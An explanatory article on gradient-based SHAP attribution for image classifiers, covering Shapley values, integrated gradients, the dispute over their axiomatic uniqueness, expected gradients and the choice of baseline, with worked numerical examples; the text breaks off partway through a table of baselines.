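# Gradient-based SHAP attribution in image classifiers, at the pixels and at intermediate layers

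## What does an attribution map say about an image classifier?

Gradient-based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) methods explain the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. They divide the classifier's score for one category among the pixels of the picture, or among the numbers the classifier computes at some stage between the pixels and the score. Each pixel's or intermediate number's share of the score is its attribution, and an attribution map shows the attributions drawn over the image. The rule for dividing the score comes from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a way to split the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants. Applying the rule exactly to a photograph is computationally infeasible, so gradient-based methods estimate the shares from the classifier's derivatives.

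Attribution maps are meant for people who have to judge a classifier's output but cannot follow the millions of multiplications behind it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a map could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction. Whether the doctor can rely on the map for this depends on what its numbers measure.

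### From pixels to a class score

Much of the research on attribution maps concerns convolutional neural networks. A standard example is VGG-16, a 16-layer network that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

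The first layer applies small filters to these numbers. Each filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels across all three colours, so it has 27 weights. It multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight and adds up the results, together with a constant. The filter then moves along by one pixel and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the whole image. A further step, the rectifier or ReLU, turns every negative result into zero. This produces a two-dimensional grid of numbers called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer and therefore 64 channels, with about 3.2 million activations in total. Training sets the weights, but Birchfield (2026) notes in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that the first-layer filters of trained networks often end up looking like the edge detectors that engineers used to design by hand, whatever task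 the network was trained for.

Each later layer works in the same way on the channels of the layer before it. A filter in the second layer spans all 64 channels and has 576 weights. Between groups of layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block of activations, which halves the height and width of every channel. VGG-16 pools five times, shrinking the grid from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Activations in later layers also depend on a larger region of the image, called the receptive field. It covers 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two, and much more in later layers. The stages between the pixels and the output are all called intermediate layers.

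The last three layers, which have no spatial arrangement, combine the remaining 25,088 activations into 1,000 numbers called logits, one per category. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total of all the results. In a network with only the categories "cat", "dog" and "truck", logits of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 88, 12 and 1 per cent.

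A class's probability depends on the logits of the other classes as well as its own. Suppose that the logit for "dog" falls from 3 to 1 and no other logit changes. The probability of "cat" rises from 88 to 98 per cent, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial images to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. The same reasoning favours explaining the logit in attribution, at least when the question is about one class by itself.

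### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel value is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used for training updates, computes this rate for all 150,528 input values in one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues explain the use of gradients by starting with a simpler model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but near any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradients as weights. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, and so ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in them would change the score.

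The gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives *x* no importance, yet the output would be 0 instead of 1 if *x* were 0. Something similar can happen with a photograph in which a cat's ear is so distinct that sharpening it slightly would add nothing to the logit for "cat". The ear may account for a good part of the score and still have a gradient near zero.

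Crediting the ear requires a comparison with an image in which it is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore define attributions relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. They argue that people make the same comparison when they blame an event on a cause, since they have in mind what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they propose an all-black image as the baseline. They also ask for completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. If the logit for "cat" is 9 for the photograph and 1 for a black image, complete attributions sum to 8. Pixels that lower the score have negative attributions, which maps often show in blue, with positive ones in red.

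Each attribution map is computed for one output of the classifier, so a photograph of a cat has one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, point out that a map for a class other than the predicted one can be useful, because it can help show whether the image contains evidence for or against that class.

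Completeness determines only the sum of the attributions. Infinitely many sets of 50,176 pixel attributions add up to 8, and most of them would be worthless as explanations.

### Sharing out a payoff

Game theory has a well-studied version of this problem. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff for every group, or coalition, they could form. The question is how to divide the full group's payoff among the players.

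Suppose the players are two patches of an image, A showing a cat's ear and B showing its whiskers. Relative to its value with neither patch present, the logit for "cat" is 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both. If the patches are added one at a time, each patch's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the logit when it joins, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
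|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 3 |
| B, then A | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The shares are 3 for A and 2 for B, which add up to 5. Simpler rules give the wrong total. Crediting each patch with what it adds to the score alone gives 2 and 1, which is 2 short. Occlusion, which credits each patch with the drop in score when only that patch is removed from the full image, gives 4 and 3, which is 2 too many. Both errors come from the 2 points that the patches add only in combination. The first rule ignores these points, occlusion counts them twice, and the Shapley value splits them equally.

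For a set *N* of players with payoff function *v*, the share of player *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every coalition *S* that leaves out *i*. The bracket is what *i* adds to that coalition, and the fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two players, both fractions are one half, so the table uses a plain average.

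Three players can be added in six orders. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone but only 25 together, and their shares are about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3. Each player gets less than it would earn alone because their contributions partly overlap, whereas the two patches each get more.

The argument for this rule is that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms, as Shapley proved in 1953. Efficiency, an older name for completeness, requires the shares to add up to the payoff of the full group. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to get the same share. The null player axiom gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff. Linearity requires that when one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two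 games. For a classifier, this means that the attributions for the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits are the "cat" attributions minus the "dog" attributions.

### Turning a prediction into a game

A classifier maps a complete image to scores, so applying Shapley values to it requires defining a payoff for when only some of the pixels take part. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as a general way to do this. SHAP treats the input features (here, the pixels) as players and defines a coalition's payoff as the model's expected output given only the values of the features in that coalition. This payoff is the model's average output when no pixel is known and its output for the actual image when every pixel is known. The SHAP values are the Shapley values of this game, and they add up to the difference between those two outputs.

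Lundberg and Lee state the axioms somewhat differently. Under their consistency axiom, a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present. They also tested the rule against human judgement. In one test, they asked 52 people how to divide $5 that three men had won together. The men had scored 5, 4 and 0 in a quiz, and the highest score set the winnings. The Shapley shares are $3, $2 and $0. People's divisions agreed much better with SHAP than with two earlier attribution methods. This supports the rule as a notion of fair credit in a game that people can understand at a glance, but a photograph with 50,176 players is too complex for that.

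The definition is difficult to apply in practice because each of the 27 weights in a first-layer filter needs a number to multiply, and a convolutional network has no input that means "unknown". Most models have this limitation (*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, 2023), so removing a pixel means replacing its value. Even a value of zero represents a colour. In VGG-16 that colour is the average of the training images rather than black, because Simonyan and Zisserman subtract this average from every pixel before the first layer. If the replacement, or baseline, is a fixed colour, a pixel that already matches it can get no credit, since "removing" it changes nothing, as Chen, Covert and colleagues note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). With a black baseline, for example, the fur of a black cat would get no credit.

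The alternative is to average over many replacement values taken from other images. Lundberg and Lee's definition requires values that fit the pixels still in place, which are hard to find because hardly any other photograph will match this one on several thousand pixels. They therefore suggest treating the pixels as independent and drawing the replacements without regard to what remains. This produces composites of two photographs that are unlike anything in the network's training data. The choice of which images to draw from also matters.

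These versions of the game can assign different credit to the same input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a model with two inputs, *x* and *y*, whose output is the square of *y* and does not depend on *x*. In the data, *x* and *y* are both 5 in one rare case and both low otherwise. When the replacements have to fit the known values, learning that *x* is 5 reveals that *y* is also 5, so *x* receives half of the credit, about 11.25 out of 22.5. With a fixed baseline, *x* receives none. Both answers satisfy Shapley's axioms, each for its own game. The uniqueness theorem therefore gives less support to any particular map than it seems to, because it determines a single division of credit only after the game has been chosen. Neighbouring pixels closely resemble one another, so the choice of game should matter for images.

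Even once the game is defined, the formula requires the payoff of every coalition, and *n* players form 2ⁿ coalitions. A photograph cut into 16 large squares has 65,536 coalitions, which is manageable. Cut into 49 squares, it has about 563 trillion, and a computer that classified a thousand images a second would need nearly 18,000 years to evaluate them all. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image is a player, the number of coalitions has 15,105 digits. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit of exact computation at 20 to 25 inputs.

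Sampling some of the joining orders at random gives an unbiased estimate, but following a single order from the baseline to the full image means running the network once for every pixel, about fifty thousand times. Gradients are appealing for images because they need far fewer runs. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image, needs only 20 to 300. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed the method, make this comparison in its favour.

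More computing power would not remove another limit, which is that different games can produce the same map. With two patches, the game has four payoffs, but the map shows only two numbers. We can treat the two quiz players other than the man who scored nothing as patches, A (the ear) and B (the whiskers), and change the payoffs so that A alone brings the logit to 5, B alone to 4, and both together to 5. The shares are still 3 and 2, so the map is identical to the first game's. But in the first game the network needs both patches to reach a high score, while in this one either patch nearly suffices, and covering the whiskers would not lower the logit.

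Shapley values for pixels depend only on the score the network gives each input. Two networks that assign the same scores to all possible images therefore get the same map, even if one has learned to combine ears with whiskers and the other computes its scores through entirely different intermediate layers. Sundararajan and colleagues make this an axiom because they think credit for an output should not depend on implementation details. That is reasonable for dividing up a score, but it means that even exact Shapley values for pixels don't explain how the network reached the score.

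## How can gradients stand in for Shapley values?

A single gradient is a poor substitute for a Shapley value because a function can saturate, or flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable, x. Where the function is flat, its gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, a common variant that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. But the gradient is 1 when x is between 0 and 1, so a method that collected gradients along the way from the baseline to the input would capture the function's increase.

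For a linear model, one gradient is enough to compute Shapley values, because each pixel's gradient is the same for every image. A pixel's contribution is its gradient times the difference between its values in the image and the baseline. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, occlusion and integrated gradients all give exact Shapley values for linear models when the baseline is zero. A deep network is close to linear only over short distances, so integrated gradients computes gradients at short steps from the baseline to the image.

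### Adding up small steps

Let *f* be the logit, *x* the image and *x*′ the baseline, and divide the straight line between the two into *m* equal steps. If the baseline is black, the point halfway along is the same photograph at half brightness. In one step, pixel *i* moves by 1/*m* of its total distance, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, and changes the score by roughly that amount times its current gradient. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives the pixel's attribution. As *m* grows, the sum becomes an integral:

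$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

Here *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to image. For the saturating function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the change is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the function's total increase.

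Completeness follows from the chain rule. Write *g*(*t*) for the score at point *t* on the line. All the pixels move at once as *t* increases, so the score changes at the rate

$$g'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr).$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), the score for the image minus the score for the baseline. This equality is the fundamental theorem for line integrals. It holds for any reasonably smooth path between the baseline and the image, so completeness is not a reason to prefer the straight path.

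The proof needs gradients to exist along the line, but networks with rectifiers and max pooling have kinks where gradients do not exist. Usually the line crosses a kink at a single point, which does not affect the integral. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that the line can also run along a kink. For example, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has a kink wherever the two features are equal, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In an image classifier, pooling could produce such a tie where the photograph and the baseline are both perfectly uniform. If the software picks one of the tied activations, the attributions still add up to the right total, because the activations rise together, but the division among the pixels is arbitrary.

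In practice a computer evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points, so the attributions add up only approximately to the difference in scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), which deals with networks for graph-shaped data, proves that the gap equals the error of the numerical integration. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores is therefore a quick way to see whether there were too few points. This checks only the total, since an error of +1 on one pixel and −1 on another would cancel out.

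### The cost-sharing rule behind the formula

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind this formula in 1974, in a book on games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists have used it to share costs. Suppose two towns take 60 and 30 units of water from the same plant. The rule considers both demands growing in proportion from zero to their full size. At each point, a town's marginal cost is the cost of supplying it with slightly more water, and the town pays the average of these marginal costs for each unit it takes. Integrated gradients is the same rule with pixel values in place of demands, the logit in place of the cost and the baseline in place of zero demand, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge.

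Sundararajan and Najmi explain how the Aumann–Shapley rule follows from the ordinary Shapley value. Each pixel's change from its baseline value to its actual value is split into *m* small steps, and each step counts as a separate player. The players join in random order, and each receives credit for the change it makes in *f*. When *m* is large, the pixels usually advance at about the same rate, so the path from baseline to image stays close to the straight line. For example, by the time 30 per cent of the players have joined, nearly every pixel has made about 30 per cent of its change. If *f* is smooth, the Shapley values of the steps, summed for each pixel, approach that pixel's integrated gradient as *m* grows. Belahcen and Mussard (2026) prove a version of this limit in *Aumann-SHAP*.

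Integrated gradients is therefore a Shapley value of a different game from the one in the previous section. The players in this game are small changes in brightness, and a pixel can be partly present instead of only fully present or absent.

### One straight path or many paths along the edges

Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even with only two features. For *f* = *x*₁²*x*₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output is 0 if either feature is 0, and 1 if both are 1. Whichever feature changes from 0 to 1 second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients uses the gradients along the line from baseline to input. At the point (*t*, *t*) on this line, the gradient is 2*x*₁*x*₂ = 2*t*² for *x*₁ and *x*₁² = *t*² for *x*₂. Their averages over *t* from 0 to 1 are 2/3 and 1/3. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, both gradients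 equal *t* and both averages are 1/2, so the two methods agree.

| Function | Input | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂ | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| *x*₁²*x*₂ | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | (1, 3) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ | (5, 1) | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |

Splitting each feature's move into smaller steps brings the Shapley shares closer to the integrated-gradients shares. For *x*₁²*x*₂, the shares are 7/12 and 5/12 when each feature moves in two half-steps. With 50 steps each, they are within half a percentage point of the integrated-gradients shares, 2/3 and 1/3.

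With two features, the difference can be drawn on a square, with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. Adding *x*₁ and then *x*₂ follows two edges of the square, and the reverse order follows the other two. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over both routes, while integrated gradients takes the diagonal. For *n* features the square becomes an *n*-dimensional cube, with one diagonal and *n*! routes along its edges, one for each order of adding the features. The Shapley value depends only on the outputs at the corners. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), *x*₁²*x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₂ are equal at every corner, so they must get the same Shapley values. Their integrated gradients differ because the two functions have different gradients along the diagonal.

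Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive how each method generally divides credit for a product of powers of features, with each feature measured from its baseline value. Integrated gradients credits each feature in proportion to its exponent, whereas the Shapley value splits the credit equally. The two methods therefore agree on any sum of products in which no feature has an exponent above 1. A network with rectifiers generally does not have this form, because its output can be nonlinear in a single pixel.

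It is harder to say which division is better. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a case in which *x*₁ has an exponent of 100 and *x*₂ an exponent of 1, and they find the equal split naive and the 100-to-1 split equitable. Belahcen and Mussard go further and treat the split into thirds as the ground truth, from which the Shapley value departs by an "irreducible" bias. But their ground truth is the Aumann–Shapley integral itself, so the comparison is circular. An equally simple argument supports the split into halves, since removing either feature brings the output down to 0. If the question is what the ear contributes by being in the picture at all, the corners matter and the output at half the ear's brightness is irrelevant.

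A more serious difficulty is that, with the minimum function, integrated gradients can give a feature less credit when an increase in that feature raises the output. Suppose the logit for "cat" equals the weaker of two pieces of evidence, with whiskers at 1 and an ear at 3. The whiskers are the weaker evidence all along the line from zero, so integrated gradients gives them full credit. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between this answer and an equal split, which is the Shapley answer, as somewhat subjective. Now suppose the whiskers rise from 1 to 4 while the ear stays at 3. The logit rises from 1 to 3, but the ear is now the weaker evidence, so the whiskers' attribution drops from 1 to 0. Their Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

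With a black baseline, the straight line passes through darker copies of the photograph. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these more realistic than the images on the routes along the edges, which have some pixels blacked out. With another photograph as the baseline, the straight line is a cross-fade between the two, and SHAP's gradient explainer averages over many such lines.

### The dispute over uniqueness

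Researchers have also tried other paths. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions one that gradually removes a blur from the image and another that adapts its route to reduce noise in the map. Each path yields its own complete set of attributions, so the choice of a straight line needs justification.

Path methods integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that these are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the null player axiom and implementation invariance (equal attributions for networks with equal outputs). They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Symmetry means that two features with interchangeable roles in the function get equal attributions if their values are equal in the image and equal in the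 baseline. They conceded that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all of these axioms.

The first claim relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 cost-sharing theorem, which Lundstrom and colleagues show does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumes that a larger demand never lowers the total cost and that no one's share is negative. But a logit can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. This allows methods that Friedman's theorem excludes, namely those whose paths double back.

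For example, with *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ again, the path could go once around the whole square before stopping at (1, 1). First *x*₁ rises to 1, which doesn't change *f* because *x*₂ is still 0. Then *x*₂ rises to 1, which adds 1 to its attribution. Next *x*₁ falls back to 0, which subtracts 1 from its attribution. Then *x*₂ falls to 0 and *x*₁ rises to 1, and neither step changes *f*. Finally *x*₂ rises to 1, which adds another 1 to its attribution. The attributions are −1 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other axioms on the list, but *x*₁ has a negative attribution even though it can only increase the output. A monotone path, on which no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value, cannot produce this result, and neither can an average of monotone paths.

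Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that the claim is false as stated if "path methods" means only monotone paths and averages of them. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths. They leave open whether the claim is true if paths that double back also count.

An additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, repairs the claim. It forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the null player axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths. For networks with rectifiers and max pooling, the result holds as long as the paths do not run along kinks. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both averages of this kind, so the theorem does not favour either. The axiom may be too strict for internal units, whose activations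 can rise and fall again while the image changes steadily.

The second claim also had a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found other paths that preserve symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features match in both the image and the baseline, so a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients is the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies both axioms.

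Sundararajan and Najmi had meanwhile proposed a separate list of axioms for each rule. Both lists include linearity, the null player axiom, symmetry and affine scale invariance. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the only rule that satisfies these four and demand monotonicity, which requires that a feature's attribution never fall as the feature grows if the output never falls either. The whiskers example violated this axiom. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality leaves only integrated gradients. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

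Lundstrom and colleagues find the same flaw in the proof for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi write the classifier's function as the difference between two functions that never decrease, and treat each as a cost-sharing problem. But a method can satisfy linearity and affine scale invariance and still assign negative shares in those problems. Requiring non-decreasing positivity repairs this claim too.

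With the proofs in order, the choice between the rules depends on whether proportionality or demand monotonicity matters more. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors who pool their money than for the inputs of a machine-learning model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. For attribution maps, demand monotonicity is arguably more useful, because people are likely to read a fainter patch as weaker evidence. Integrated gradients does not guarantee demand monotonicity, and its popularity for images owes more to its speed.

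### How close the two rules come in practice

Ancona and colleagues tested on three small networks how well integrated gradients and other fast methods approximate Shapley values, using a baseline of zero throughout.

| Task | Inputs | Shapley values for comparison | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease, mostly from voice measurements | 18 | exact, from 262,144 network evaluations per case | 100 |
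| Classifying DNA sequences | 200 positions | sampled, about 800,000 iterations per case | 50 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) | 784 pixels | sampled, 6 million evaluations in about 4 hours | 50 |

They measured the typical size of the errors and the rank correlation, which shows whether two methods put the features in the same order. They plot these results instead of listing them, and conclude that methods based on backpropagation, including integrated gradients, are "fast but coarse" approximations. Their own slower approximation came closer to the Shapley values on all three tasks. On the digits, the gap was significant and the gradient-based maps also looked noisier. They suspect that small local fluctuations in the gradient cause this noise.

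The structure of convolutional networks probably contributes to the mismatch. Blacking out a random half of an image's pixels fills it with sharp specks, which strongly activate first-layer filters that detect edges. Dimming the image to half brightness keeps its original edges but makes them fainter. The two rules therefore base their shares on the network's outputs for very different images.

Comparisons on larger networks take a lot of computation. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) studies networks that process an image as a grid of patches. It reports that KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the outputs for randomly chosen coalitions, needed between 300,000 and 1.2 million evaluations to converge, which took 30 minutes to 2 hours. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred evaluations.

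Belahcen and Mussard compared the two rules on handwritten digits, using an 18-layer network that classifies 99.7 per cent of them correctly. The baseline was an image of a 1 and the input was an image of a 7, which differed in 109 pixels. For these pixels they estimated Shapley values and a finite version of the Aumann–Shapley rule with 10 steps per pixel, both from random orders and without gradients. They then turned the 1 into the 7 pixel by pixel, starting with the highest attributions. The probability of "7" reached 50 per cent after 4 pixels with the Aumann–Shapley order and 5 with the Shapley order, and 90 per cent after 6 with both. When they started with the pixels that differed most in brightness, it took 14 pixels to reach 50 per cent and 21 to reach 90 per cent.

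Over the whole sequence, the two rules scored 0.8928 and 0.8916, compared with 0.11 for a random order. A gap that small on a single pair of images is no evidence that either rule is better, but it shows that the two can agree closely on the most important pixels. This is compatible with the coarse match that Ancona and colleagues found, since they measured agreement across all 784 pixels and used gradients.

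On data about loan applicants, Belahcen and Mussard found that the Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule ranked the features differently for 17 of 138 people, or 12.3 per cent. Only two or three features had changed for the average applicant, which left few features to rank differently. In one medical example, the two rules gave cholesterol's share of a three-feature interaction opposite signs, with +0.0034 under the Shapley value and −0.0044 under the Aumann–Shapley rule.

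Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained two classifiers to detect positive or negative sentiment from the internal features of a language model, GPT-2 Small. On the linear classifier, integrated gradients, gradient × input and SHAP gave identical attributions, as the algebra requires. On the other, a network with 116 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, the rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and the two gradient methods agreed better with each other than with SHAP. Some of that disagreement may come from the SHAP values, because Xie and Al-Moubayed computed them with DeepExplainer, another fast approximation.

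## What does SHAP's gradient explainer compute?

Integrated gradients compares an image with a single baseline, which somebody has to choose. SHAP's gradient explainer compares the image with many baselines from a background set and averages the results. The method behind it is expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*. In the notation used for integrated gradients, the attribution of pixel *i* is

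$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; t \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\right].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over two random choices. One is the baseline *x*′, drawn from a distribution *D* that usually makes every image in the background set equally likely. The other is the position *t* on the straight line from the baseline to the image, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

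Writing the method as one average lets it use far fewer gradients. Integrated gradients with 100 baselines and 50 points on each line would take 5,000 gradients. The integral along each line is an average, so random samples can estimate the average over baselines and the average along each line at the same time, with a single point on each line.

### Sampling step by step

For one image and one class, the gradient explainer works as follows:

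1. Draw an image at random from the background set.
2. Draw a number *t* between 0 and 1 and blend the two images, giving the photograph a weight of *t* and the background image a weight of 1 − *t*.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at the blended image.
4. Multiply each pixel's gradient by the difference between its value in the photograph and its value in the background image.
5. Repeat these steps and average the products.

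According to SHAP's documentation, the explainer takes 200 samples by default, in batches of 50. A map for one class therefore requires 200 gradients, about as many as a careful run of integrated gradients with one baseline. The explainer computes a map for every output unless the user asks for only the top-ranked classes, so a network with 1,000 categories requires 200,000 gradients. It explains whatever the model outputs, so a user who wants to explain logits has to leave out the softmax step.

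The function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ illustrates the effect of the average, with (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) and (0, 1) as the background set.

| Baseline | Point on the line | Gradient there | Input minus baseline | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (*t*, *t*) | (*t*, *t*) | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | (*t*, 1) | (1, *t*) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Average | | | | 3/4 and 1/4 |

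In the second baseline, *x*₂ already has the value 1, so *x*₁ gets all the credit. Expected gradients gives 3/4 to *x*₁ and 1/4 to *x*₂, whereas the first baseline alone gives 1/2 to each. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the total is 1 in every row, and adding the second baseline changes only how that total is divided.

For this function, 3/4 and 1/4 are also the exact Shapley values of the game in which missing features take their values from a random member of the background set, because integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree for a plain product. They disagree for most functions, so expected gradients generally only approximates SHAP values. According to the documentation of Captum, another attribution library, the approximation assumes that the features are independent and that their effects add up linearly. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, and their effects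 in a deep network do not add up linearly.

### How large the sampling error is

Single samples vary a lot. In the example, a sample with the baseline (0, 0) and *t* = 0.3 gives 0.3 to each feature, while any sample with the baseline (0, 1) gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. The standard deviation is about 0.32 for each feature. The typical error is about 0.14 after averaging 5 samples, Captum's default, and about 0.02 after averaging 200. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

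In a photograph, the attribution for each input value has its own sampling error. The attributions should add up to the image's score minus the average score over the background set, a property called completeness, which provides a partial check. But the sum is exact only in the limit of many samples, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports that it converges more slowly than for integrated gradients with the same number of samples.

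In a 2019 preprint of their paper, Erion and colleagues compared attributions from smaller samples with those from all 1,000 background examples, and found that they had settled by 100 to 200 samples. That test used artificial data with 60 features, so it doesn't show that 200 samples are enough for a photograph. With a background set of 1,000 images, 200 random draws leave about four fifths of the set unused. Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but no more accurate. Rerunning the explainer with a different seed is a simple way to see which bright spots are stable.

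### Optional smoothing

The gradient explainer can also add noise to the photograph, an idea taken from SmoothGrad. This 2017 method makes several copies of an image with random noise added, computes a saliency map for each copy and averages the maps. A network's gradients can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person, and averaging evens out these fluctuations.

The local smoothing option sets the standard deviation of the noise, which is zero by default. *背景知识*, a Chinese-language blog post, reproduces the library's code for the neural-network framework TensorFlow. That code adds the noise before the blending and subtraction, so each sample's attributions are for a slightly different image. The attributions then add up to the average score of the noisy copies minus the average score of the background images. If the logit for "cat" is 9 for the photograph but averages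 7 for the noisy copies, the attributions total 2 points less than they would without noise. A setting of 0.1 adds substantial noise if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but negligible noise if they run from 0 to 255.

Sturmfels and colleagues point out that expected gradients comes close to SmoothGrad even without this option if the baselines are noisy copies of the image. They suggest this may explain why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Independent noise on every pixel makes neighbouring pixels less alike, so the network can no longer use one pixel to represent its neighbours.

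### What the background set decides

With a black baseline, a black cat's fur gets no credit, however large the gradient is, because the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero there. Sturmfels and colleagues compare this to a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero, that level would get no credit for the model's prediction of high risk.

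The same factor can exaggerate the importance of pixels whose values are far from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey warn that with a zero baseline, an attribution mixes how much a pixel matters to the model with how far its value is from zero.

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a single colour, each with its own idea of a missing pixel:

| Baseline | What a missing pixel looks like | Drawback |
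|---|---|---|
| Farthest possible image | the extreme value farthest from its actual one | still contains much of the original image |
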